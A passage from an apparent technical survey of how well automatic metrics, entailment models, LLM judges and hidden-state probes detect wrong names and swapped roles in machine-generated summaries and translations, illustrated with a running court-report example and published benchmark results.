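| Date or time changed | 93–100% | 72% | 0.003 |
| Pronoun or its referent changed | 40–61% | 89% | 0.013 |

COMETKiwi's score fell about three times as far for a wrong name as for a wrong technical term (0.037). That reverses the pattern in COMET, where ordinary nouns counted for more than names. Numbers and dates still had little effect. COMETKiwi's result for reversed roles is more surprising, because the general-purpose embeddings were much weaker on them. However, this test used minimal pairs, as did the one that had made the original COMET look sound. Someone checking a real translation has only one version and must decide whether its score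 is low enough to be suspicious.

In the hardest name tests in *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for translation metrics, the faulty translation copies the reference except for one name, while the correct translation expresses the same content in different words. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference will tend to prefer the faulty one. Another set of tests keeps the same names but swaps their positions, so that a speaker who visited Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936 instead visits Zurich in 1932 and Oslo in 1936. After a second round of tests, *ACES* (2023) still found that reference-based metrics rely too heavily on the reference.

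*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) used 6,902 ACES examples to measure how much COMET depends on the reference. Replacing the source lowered COMET's average score from 0.88 to 0.84, whereas replacing the reference lowered it to 0.45. A score that depends so heavily on the reference is a poor measure of faithfulness to the source, particularly if the reference contains a wrong name.

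In November 2026 Kim and colleagues reported that this is a serious problem even for strong recent metrics, but the score increases they found may come from rewording in the references. They replaced names in human reference translations and left the machine translation unchanged. The score went up in 27% of cases for xCOMET and in 23% for MetricX-24. The average chrF score also rose, by 43 points, and putting a wrong name into a reference can't by itself make it more similar to a correct translation. In their published German example, the clean reference contains no name, and the altered version begins with "Weber" and has different wording throughout. The program seems to have altered a different translation, in which the recogniser had mistaken an ordinary word for a name.

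Results from actual translation systems also suggest that a general quality score is a poor way to check names. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), three approaches had similar COMET scores, but Gemini translated names more accurately on the competition's separate measure, the share of names that matched an approved translation. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) attributes the weakness of COMET and the overlap score BLEU to how little of a sentence names make up. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), models whose translations scored high on a reference-free version of COMET still often turned one entity into several.

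### Comparing who did what to whom

Goodrich and colleagues proposed in 2019 to extract triples of subject, verb and object from texts and compare them. The court report gives (Lopez, sue, Weiss) and the inverted summary gives (Weiss, sue, Lopez), so the two don't match. The score can be calculated like entity precision, with triples in place of names. The inverted summary then scores 0/1, compared with 3/3 for entity precision.

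Faithful sentences can fail the same test.

| Sentence | Grammatical subject, verb and object | After converting passives | Matches the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez. | (Weiss, sue, Lopez) | (Weiss, sue, Lopez) | No, correctly |
| Karl Weiss was sued by Maria Lopez. | (Weiss, sue, Lopez) | (Lopez, sue, Weiss) | Only after conversion |
| Maria Lopez took Karl Weiss to court. | (Lopez, take, Weiss) | (Lopez, take, Weiss) | No, a false alarm |

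If the source says "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss", a crude extractor produces the same triple for the faithful "Karl Weiss was sued by Maria Lopez" as for the inverted "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez". Semantic role labels avoid this by marking who acts and who is acted upon, whatever the grammar. If the labelling program is right, Lopez is the agent in both the source and the faithful passive. SRLScore, which Fan, Aumiller and Gertz introduced in 2023, compares texts by these roles.

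Extraction has to succeed in both the source and the summary. If a program extracts 90% of triples correctly from each text, and its mistakes are independent, about 19% of faithful triples will fail to match (1 − 0.9²). In 2021 Nan and colleagues considered relation extraction too inaccurate for practical use. It is more dependable where texts follow a template, which news reports do not. *MEMWM* also compares extracted facts, and it uses fixed rules to extract them from the pages of a simulated online shop.

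Paraphrase is harder to handle, because a matching rule has to accept "took to court" for "sued" but reject exchanged names. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, count two triples as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.85, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This rule could accept triples with swapped names. In the Greek experiment by Kalogeros and colleagues, reversing the roles lowered the average similarity by only 0.004 to 0.028, depending on the model. That experiment used whole sentences in two languages rather than triples, but if triples behave similarly, (Weiss, sue, Lopez) would easily pass as a match for (Lopez, sue, Weiss).

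### The Composite Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues use this matching in the Composite Hallucination Index, or CHI, which combines three scores. EHI covers named entities, RHI* covers subject-verb-object triples, and QHI covers quantities. Each compares three sets of items: I from the source, R from a reference summary and G from the generated summary. EHI has five parts:

- EF = 3|I ∩ R ∩ G| / (|I| + |R| + |G|), for names found in all three texts
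- PH = 2|R ∩ G| / (|R| + |G|), for names shared by the reference and the summary
- OF = 2|I ∩ G| / (|I| + |G|), for names shared by the source and the summary
- NH, the share of the summary's names that appear in neither other text
- LF = (|R| − |I ∩ R| + |I ∩ R ∩ G|) / (|R| + |G|), intended to measure names that the reference includes and the summary omits

The first two count in the summary's favour:

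EHI = (e^EF + e^PH) / (e^EF + e^PH + e^OF + e^NH + e^LF)

RHI* and QHI have the same structure, though RHI* has a sixth part for relations that are only partly grounded. CHI is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls the total down sharply:

CHI = 3 / (1/EHI + 1/RHI* + 1/QHI)

If a summary contains no quantities, the mean includes only the other two scores. The table shows the results of the formulas for the court report. The first summary is the reference, dates are left out, and triples must match exactly.

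| Summary | EHI | RHI* | CHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Oslo. | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun in Oslo. | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez in Oslo. | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The relation score reveals the inversion, but the entity score is the same as for the faithful summary. With the looser matching of triples, RHI* for the inversion could return to 0.55.

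The example also shows problems with the formula, since a summary identical to its reference gets only 0.51 for its entities. Even with EF and PH at 1 and the other parts at 0, EHI and QHI could not exceed 0.64, and RHI* could not exceed 0.58. Yet the paper's case studies include an EHI of 0.92, an RHI* of 0.89 and a QHI of 0.95, which the printed formulas can't produce. As printed, LF also rises when a summary includes more of the reference's names, although it is meant to fall. QHI accepts any number within 5% of the original, so 1980 would match 1970 if the rule applies to years.

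Katwe and colleagues tested CHI on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems that people had rated for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source. Their main result is a rank correlation of 0.66 between the systems' average CHI scores and their average ratings. But those ratings combine all four qualities, and only consistency concerns faithfulness.

| Measure | Correlation with all four ratings, by system | Correlation with consistency, by system | Correlation with consistency, by summary |
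|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| EHI alone | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| RHI* alone | 0.56 | 0.51 | Not reported |
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The relation score alone correlated better with consistency than the full index did, so adding names and quantities made the measure less useful for finding unfaithful systems. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only 16 systems. CHI was close to useless for individual summaries, but the consistency ratings varied little, with 82% of the summaries getting the top mark.

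CHI does well on the other ratings because its score rises when a summary contains what the reference contains, which is a sensible test of relevance. But this means a name missing from the source can also raise the score if the reference includes it, and XSum's references often include such names.

Comparing names also leads to errors when the summary and the source use different names for the same thing. In a medical example from Katwe and colleagues, a faithful summary used "heart attack" where the source had "myocardial infarction", and a faulty one contained invented medical conditions. The faulty summary had the higher entity score, 0.298 against 0.272. When a medical dictionary was used to map each term to a standard concept, the faithful summary scored higher, 0.470 against 0.345, but the faulty one still did marginally better on CHI as a whole. Across 50 medical articles, using the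 dictionary raised the average entity score by only 0.007.

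## Can a model that judges meaning find the error?

To catch an inversion such as "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez", a program has to compare what the summary and the source mean, not just their names and words. It can use an entailment model to check whether the source implies the summary, answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers, or prompt a large language model to judge the summary. Each method can in principle catch the inversion, but they miss it for different reasons.

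### Does the report imply the summary?

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns probabilities to three labels. Assuming the premise is true, "entailment" means the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" means it is false, and "neutral" means it could be either. To check a summary, a program uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Many of these models were trained on MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Its premises come from existing texts, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

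Strictly speaking, the inverted summary is neutral, because Weiss might also have sued Lopez. A checker should therefore flag every claim that the source doesn't entail, not only those it contradicts.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that BERT trained on MNLI did little better than guessing on real summaries. They instead trained BERT on a million examples made from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and called the resulting model FactCC. Each example starts as a sentence copied from an article, so it is consistent with the article by definition. A program may then paraphrase the sentence by translating it into another language and back, and the example is still labelled "consistent". To make an inconsistent example, the program replaces a name, number or pronoun, or negates a verb.

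To replace a name, the program picks another at random from the same article. "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss" might become "Maria Lopez sued Judge Tanaka", or even "Maria Lopez sued Oslo", because people, places and institutions are all in one pool. In one of the paper's examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A model can reject sentences like these without understanding the article.

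None of these changes exchanges two names, so FactCC is not deliberately trained on role inversion. It might still learn to compare roles, because that is one way to tell that Lopez did not sue Tanaka. But it could also learn to flag claims whose names never occur together in the article. That would catch the Tanaka error but miss the inversion, since Lopez and Weiss do occur together.

FactCC reads the whole article but only one summary sentence at a time. If the summary says "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss. He will hear the case", the model receives the second sentence without the first, and nothing shows whom "He" refers to. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. FactCC can catch a wrong name within a single sentence. In one article, the publicist Angela Moore reported that the blues musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren, but a summary put Moore at home instead.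 A version of FactCC that also highlights the relevant words marked this claim as incorrect.

Goyal and Durrett call such training data "entity-centric" and point out two assumptions behind it: that planted errors are useful stand-ins for real ones, and that the uncorrupted text is faithful. The second assumption is safe for FactCC, which starts from source sentences, but not for methods that corrupt reference summaries, because many references in XSum already name people the article doesn't mention.

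### Scoring one pair of sentences at a time

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *SummaC* that entailment models had failed on summaries because they were trained on single sentences and then applied to whole articles. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the article did not support the last sentence. When they compared the article and summary sentence by sentence, the unsupported sentence scored at most 0.04.

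SummaC runs an entailment model on every combination of a source sentence i and a summary sentence j. It keeps the best score for each of the N summary sentences, then averages them:

score = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. The scores below are invented to show what should happen with the court report.

| Source sentence | "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez." | "Judge Tanaka will hear the case." |
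|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Oslo on Monday. | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Judge Tanaka will hear the case. | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Highest score | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The summary scores 0.51, low enough to look suspicious, but only because the entailment model gave the inverted sentence 0.03. If the model treats shared words as evidence and gives that sentence 0.97 instead, the summary scores 0.98. Averaging is another weakness, because a summary with one inverted sentence and nine perfect ones still scores about 0.9.

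A second version, SummaC-Conv, is designed to rely less on single high scores. For each summary sentence, it counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, and a small trained layer turns these counts into one number. This is unlikely to help with an inversion, because if one source sentence wrongly gets a high score and the rest get low ones, the counts look just like those for a faithful sentence.

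Comparing single sentences also causes false alarms. "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in a case that Judge Tanaka will hear" is faithful to the court report, but neither sentence of the report entails all of it. Kryściński and colleagues had given this as a reason to read the whole article. Later methods use passages longer than a sentence but shorter than the whole article. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), AlignScore compares larger chunks of text and learns from several related tasks, not just entailment. A chunk containing both sentences of the report would support the combined sentence.

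MiniCheck instead changes the training data, using GPT-4 to write examples with errors that can be subtler than FactCC's random replacements. Bai and colleagues went further by having a model choose wrong but plausible entities from the source, merge sentences about different people, and reverse causes and effects. Their checker also returns the relevant source sentences, a reason for its verdict, and a corrected sentence. For the inverted lawsuit, the corrected sentence would show an editor which names to swap.

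### Why exchanged roles fool entailment models

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed that an entailment model could do well on ordinary tests and fail completely on role inversions. They suspected that models had learned a shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, with the shortcut giving the wrong answer for exactly half of them.

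One template swaps subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that were plausible in either order, so a model couldn't use common sense to pick the right answer. BERT trained on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test but 0% on these swaps, because it labelled every pair "entailment".

The training data explains much of this. MNLI contained 2,158 examples in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise and the right answer was "entailment". Only 261 examples with the same overlap had a different answer, and in 133 of those the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked. A model could handle those 133 by learning a separate rule about "not", which leaves 128 examples to teach it that word order matters.

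BERT probably had the information it needed. McCoy and colleagues note that it did well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. Denning and colleagues found that some attention heads capture who did what to whom, but that this information only weakly influences the representation of a whole sentence. FactCC bases its decision on the same kind of whole-sentence representation. Fine-tuning can change what that representation contains, but only if the change improves performance on the training examples.

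BERT did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, but it may not have learned to compare roles. In another experiment, they left out the examples in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, such as "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". BERT then got every example of that type wrong, probably because all the passive premises in its new training data had the opposite label. A checker with this flaw would reject a correct summary whenever the source used the passive.

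HANS was also hard for crowd workers, who averaged 76% on a sample of it, while linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the answer was "entailment", so they were evidently not using the models' shortcut.

### HANS scores since 2019

Small models trained in the ordinary way still fail. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT answered 9.5% of the word-overlap traps correctly, and 55.5% with the best of several methods for removing such shortcuts. Both figures varied widely between training runs, and they cover all five kinds of trap, not just exchanged roles.

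Large language models vary much more. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several on HANS, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples from MNLI added to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the word-overlap pairs.

| Model | Entailed, no examples | Trap, no examples | Entailed, three examples | Trap, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
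| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% | 83.8% | 93.3% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 66.9% | 40.7% | 100.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-4's perfect score on the traps means it judged every swap of subject and object correctly. Mistral's 96.2% is less impressive because it also rejected nearly half of the pairs it should have accepted. A checker like that would catch most swaps but also wrongly flag nearly half of the faithful sentences.

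The three examples from MNLI made Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 much worse on the traps, which fits the idea that MNLI encourages the shortcut, but the two smaller Llama 2 models improved. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that examples greatly helped Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS. They tested base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and seem to have taken the examples from each test's own data. If so, the examples came from HANS itself rather than MNLI.

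Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested whether marking the roles explicitly helps. They gave GPT-4o graphs of each sentence's events and participants, written in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on the whole of HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They concluded that the graphs had exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o more likely to reject any pair. That helps when the two sentences differ only in who did what, but it also makes the model reject faithful paraphrases.

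The sentences in each HANS pair are short and share nearly all their words, so GPT-4's result doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when a long article swaps who sued whom. High scores on ordinary entailment tests don't guarantee it either. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from MNLI's test sentences and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. GPT-4o kept 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49%. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that had been trained on MNLI, kept 72%. If a model can answer many of the questions without knowing who or what they are about, its score is weak evidence that it tracks people and their roles.

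### Asking who filed the lawsuit

A question-answering check breaks the comparison into smaller parts. QAGS, from 2020, and QAFactEval, from 2022, both use variants of the same procedure:

1. A program picks out possible answers in the summary, such as names and other noun phrases.
2. A question generator writes a question for each of them.
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source.
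4. The program compares this answer with the one from the summary and averages the results.

Suppose the summary is "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez. Judge Tanaka will hear the case." A generator might write questions such as these.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | Exposes the inversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who filed the lawsuit? | Karl Weiss | Maria Lopez | Yes |
| Who sued Maria Lopez? | Karl Weiss | No answer | Only if the model recognises that there is none |
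| Who will hear the case? | Judge Tanaka | Judge Tanaka | No |
| Which two people does the lawsuit involve? | Weiss and Lopez | Lopez and Weiss | No |

"Who filed the lawsuit?" works best because it names neither party, so each text gives a clear answer. But a generator that replaces one name with a question word will keep the other, producing "Who sued Maria Lopez?", which the source doesn't answer. A question-answering model that relies on nearby words, a form of the HANS shortcut, may pick Karl Weiss anyway because he is the only other person in the sentence. The two answers then match, and the check counts the inverted claim as supported.

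If the generated questions cover only the judge and the people involved, every answer matches and the summary gets a perfect score. Asking more questions makes it more likely that one will be about the plaintiff, but because the score is an average, one mismatch in ten still gives 0.9.

The comparison of answers can also fail. If it counts shared words, "Karl Braun" gets half credit against "Karl Weiss", while "the plaintiff" gets none against "Maria Lopez", even if Maria Lopez is the plaintiff. QAFactEval compares answers with a trained model, which should recognise more paraphrases.

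The questions can also come from the source, as in one half of QuestEval, a method Laban and colleagues describe. The source would supply "Who sued Karl Weiss?", which the inverted summary does not answer. However, a summary also does not answer questions about details it leaves out, and any summary has to leave some out. A missing answer to a question from the source is therefore weak evidence of an error.

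### Language models as judges

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to put the source and the summary into a prompt and ask whether the source supports everything in the summary. The judge reads both texts together, so it can work out whom a pronoun refers to and combine facts from different sentences. Some prompts ask it to reason step by step before answering. For the court report, it would ideally identify Lopez as the plaintiff in the source and Weiss as the plaintiff in the summary. But the procedure doesn't require it to compare the roles, and it may overlook one reversed sentence in a long summary.

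Splitting the summary into single claims makes the comparison more systematic. FActScore and RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, both do this. "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez in Oslo on Monday" might become:

- Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez.
- The lawsuit was filed in Oslo.
- The lawsuit was filed on Monday.

The inversion is now a separate claim that the judging model has to assess. But if the final score is the share of supported claims, this sentence still gets two thirds, even though its main point is backwards. Splitting can also hide errors. In "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss. He will hear the case", the splitting program has to replace "He" with a name. If it relies on the source or on common sense, it may write "Judge Tanaka", and the judging model will approve a claim that the summary never made. Claims about two people with the same name can also pass individually,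 as they did in the biography of Dick Hanley.

Tamber and colleagues used four sets of human-labelled summaries to compare grading whole summaries with splitting them into single claims. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of the larger AlignScore model from 58% to 65%, but GPT-4o did slightly better on whole summaries (77%) than on single claims (73%). Perhaps splitting helps a small model by giving it less to read at once but removes context that a large model can use. GPT-4o's prompts also differed between the two methods, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

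Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, gives the judge annotated summaries of the same article as examples. It relies on FaithBench, which contains 75 articles, each summarized by ten different language models. Human annotators marked the errors in every summary. To grade one summary, the judge receives the other nine with the annotators' marks, including the article passages relevant to each error. If one of the nine had also made Weiss the plaintiff, the judge would have a direct warning to check who sued whom.

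Given examples this way, OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best result without examples was 68.8%, from the same model. FaithBench is harder than an ordinary sample because its designers chose articles on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

The 84.0% excludes summaries that the annotators labelled "questionable" and those they labelled "benign", which add something true that isn't in the article. Additions such as "Judge Keiko Tanaka" are still unfaithful, but FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 benign summaries. If the benign summaries are counted as errors, the share of unfaithful summaries that it caught falls from 81% to 74%.

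FaithJudge also needs human annotations of several summaries of the same article. That makes it practical for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but not for checking a summary of a new article.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An LLM judge's parametric knowledge can override the text it is supposed to use as the standard. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on questions with short reference answers by replacing the reference with a wrong entity and checking whether judges still followed it. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer is changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge that follows the reference should mark "Bing Russell" correct, but GPT-4o, when told to reason first, marked it incorrect because the answer "should be Shere Khan".

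The questions came from four existing collections. NQ-Open has questions that people typed into a search engine, SciQ has science questions, PopQA has questions about people and other entities, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. For every question, Lee and colleagues prepared one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false reference. Thirteen judges then graded both answers against both references. The loss is the fall in accuracy when the false reference replaces the original:

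loss = accuracy (original reference) − accuracy (false reference)

In the "random" version, the false reference was an entity of the same type from elsewhere in the collection. The table shows the losses for five of the judges, in percentage points.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
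| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Losses across the thirteen judges ranged from 0.4 points (GPT-5 on PopQA) to 59.8 points (Llama 3.3 70B on SciQ). Larger models were not consistently better within a family, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did much better than the ordinary one. GPT-5 followed the false references almost as well as the true ones, so the fault is not inherent in LLM judges.

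In the "plausible" version, GPT-5 wrote the false references, such as another famous goalkeeper in place of Gianluigi Buffon. Losses were much smaller, at most 22.0 points (GPT-4o on SciQ). Lee and colleagues had excluded any false reference that a judge accepted as true, so both versions contradicted the judges' knowledge, and the absurdity of the reference must matter too. Some judges may have treated "Bing Russell" as an obvious mistake in the data and ignored it to be helpful.

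There is still good evidence that a judge's knowledge contributes to the loss. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the loss almost disappeared. Losses were also larger when the false reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

When the reference answer is false, a judge that relies on its own knowledge can wrongly reject an answer that matches the reference or wrongly accept a true answer that contradicts it. GPT-4o rejected 73% of the matching answers on NQ-Open. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference on SciQ, although it accepted most answers that matched the reference.

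Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, but the same errors could affect the checking of summaries. If a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher, a judge might flag a summary that faithfully repeats this and pass one that corrects it. Kochelka and colleagues' judges showed a milder form of this bias, slightly favouring true input. A judge has no stored facts about an obscure plaintiff such as Maria Lopez, so the bias should matter less for her than for celebrities.

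With random references, instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points, while step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 40.3. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 13.0 to 8.1. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

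## Does the generating model itself carry signs that a name is wrong?

Before a model writes "Braun" in "Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun", it computes a probability for that word and a vector in each layer, called a hidden state. Entailment models and LLM judges read only the finished text, so they use neither. One possible warning sign is uncertainty, meaning that the model also gave other words a substantial probability. Another is a pattern in the hidden states that a probe, a small trained classifier, can learn to recognise.

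### Uncertainty about the next word

The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability, so it is high when the model writes something it considered unlikely. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens v that could come next:

H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v)

Suppose that after "Maria Lopez sued Karl" a model considers three surnames, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

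| Most likely surname (0.95) | Surname written | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss | Weiss | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| Weiss | Braun (0.02) | 50 | 0.23 |
| Braun | Braun | 1.05 | 0.23 |

Perplexity detects the unlucky draw in the second row, but entropy doesn't, because it measures how spread out the model's probabilities were, not how likely the chosen name was. Neither detects the error in the third row, where the model was confident in the wrong name.

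Both measures also treat "Karl Weiss" and "Mr Weiss" as different outcomes, although they mean the same. Semantic entropy corrects for this. To apply it to a name in a long text, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, cut the text just before the name and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 put two continuations in the same cluster if each implied the other. The score is the entropy of the clusters, where p(c) is the share of continuations in cluster c:

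H_sem = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

If all ten continuations name Weiss, the score is 0. If eight name Weiss and two name Braun, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. But a summary can often continue correctly in several ways, for example with the judge, the city or the day, so ten faithful continuations could have ten different meanings and also score 2.30.

This may be why uncertainty works better on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, entropy separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions very well, but it was much weaker on long texts. The trivia test was also easier by design, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

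### Whole-summary probabilities in 2022

An older experiment applied the same idea to whole summaries. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) gave 23 models news articles, each with a faithful and an unfaithful summary, and checked which summary each model assigned a higher probability. Some of the unfaithful summaries were synthetic swaps made by the same method as FactCC's training data, while others contained errors made by summarisation models.

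The table shows how often BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, preferred the faithful summary of a BBC article.

| Score | Against an entity swap | Against a model's own kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 97.1% | 48.6% |
| Log-probability per token | 95.3% | 32.1% |
| Gain from the article, per token | 72.1% | 72.4% |

By plain probability, BLOOM was nearly perfect on the swaps and no better than guessing on the other errors. Tam and colleagues suspect that the swapped summaries often read badly, so that a model would find them improbable whatever the article said. The last row tests this. For a summary s of T tokens and an article d, it subtracts the summary's log-probability without the article:

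score = (1/T) · [log P(s | d) − log P(s)]

This removes most of the penalty for bad writing, and the difference between the two kinds of error disappears.

Even this score failed on copied text. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the unfaithful summaries consisted of sentences lifted from the article, BLOOM scored the faithful summary higher less than 10% of the time. One unfaithful summary conflates two people by saying that Oliver Minatel, a passenger, felt something around his neck, and then that "the man" kept trying to leave his seat. In the article, "the man" is the stranger who attacked Minatel. Because each sentence appears in the article, a model can easily assign the summary a high probability.

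### A probe for invented names

Obeso and colleagues trained probes specifically on entities. They had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, figures and citations, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

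The labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the hidden state hᵢ of each token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and turns it into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

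pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest pᵢ of any of its tokens. The maximum suits names better than an average because "Karl" in "Karl Braun" is correct and only "Braun" is wrong. Training starts by rewarding correct scores for every token and gradually shifts to rewarding a correct maximum for each entity, so the probe can learn to react only to the wrong part.

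A second version adds LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which inserts small trainable matrices into the model's layers. This makes the hidden states more informative but can change what the model writes. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers to the original's in only 36% of comparisons. Penalising changes in the model's word probabilities raised this to 53% and barely affected detection.

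The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact++, the larger of the two question sets.

| Signal | Area under the curve | Hallucinated entities caught with 10% of correct ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 29% |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 34% |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 37% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| LoRA probe | 0.93 | 78% |

The ROC curve plots the share of hallucinated entities caught against the share of correct entities flagged, at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

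Even with an AUC of 0.93, most of the LoRA probe's warnings can be false alarms when few entities are wrong. If 5 of the 100 entities in a text are wrong, the probe would catch about 4 of them at the threshold in the table, but it would also flag 9 or 10 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. When they made Llama 3.3 70B decline to answer short factual questions whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, the accuracy of its answers rose from 28% to 50%. But it attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%, so it gave less than half as many correct answers as before.

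Still, a model's hidden states contain more information about its hallucinations than its answers to direct questions about them. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the models' responses had an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.68.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns. They report an AUC of 0.95 on long answers by Qwen2.5 7B, labeled by the same web-checking process, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. The linear probe did slightly better on medical questions.

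These figures need caution because on each dataset Liang and Wang report an AUC that matches the accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the numbers are really accuracies, they are weak evidence that the probe detects hallucinations, since a probe that never flags anything can still be right about most tokens. On one dataset, the neural probe scored 0.94 but caught only 8% of the hallucinated tokens.

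### Labels from the web, not from a source

Obeso and colleagues checked entities against the web, so their probes learn to detect factual errors, not unfaithfulness to a source. In a summary of the court report, such a probe may pass "Keiko", which is true but not in the report, and flag "Monday", which is in the report but false, whereas a faithfulness check should do the opposite. The probe may also flag obscure people, because any entity that the web search could not confirm counted as hallucinated. None of the detection tests gave the model a document to summarise, and Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly target contradictions of a source. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, so the signal might extend beyond invented entities, but Obeso and colleagues did not establish how far.

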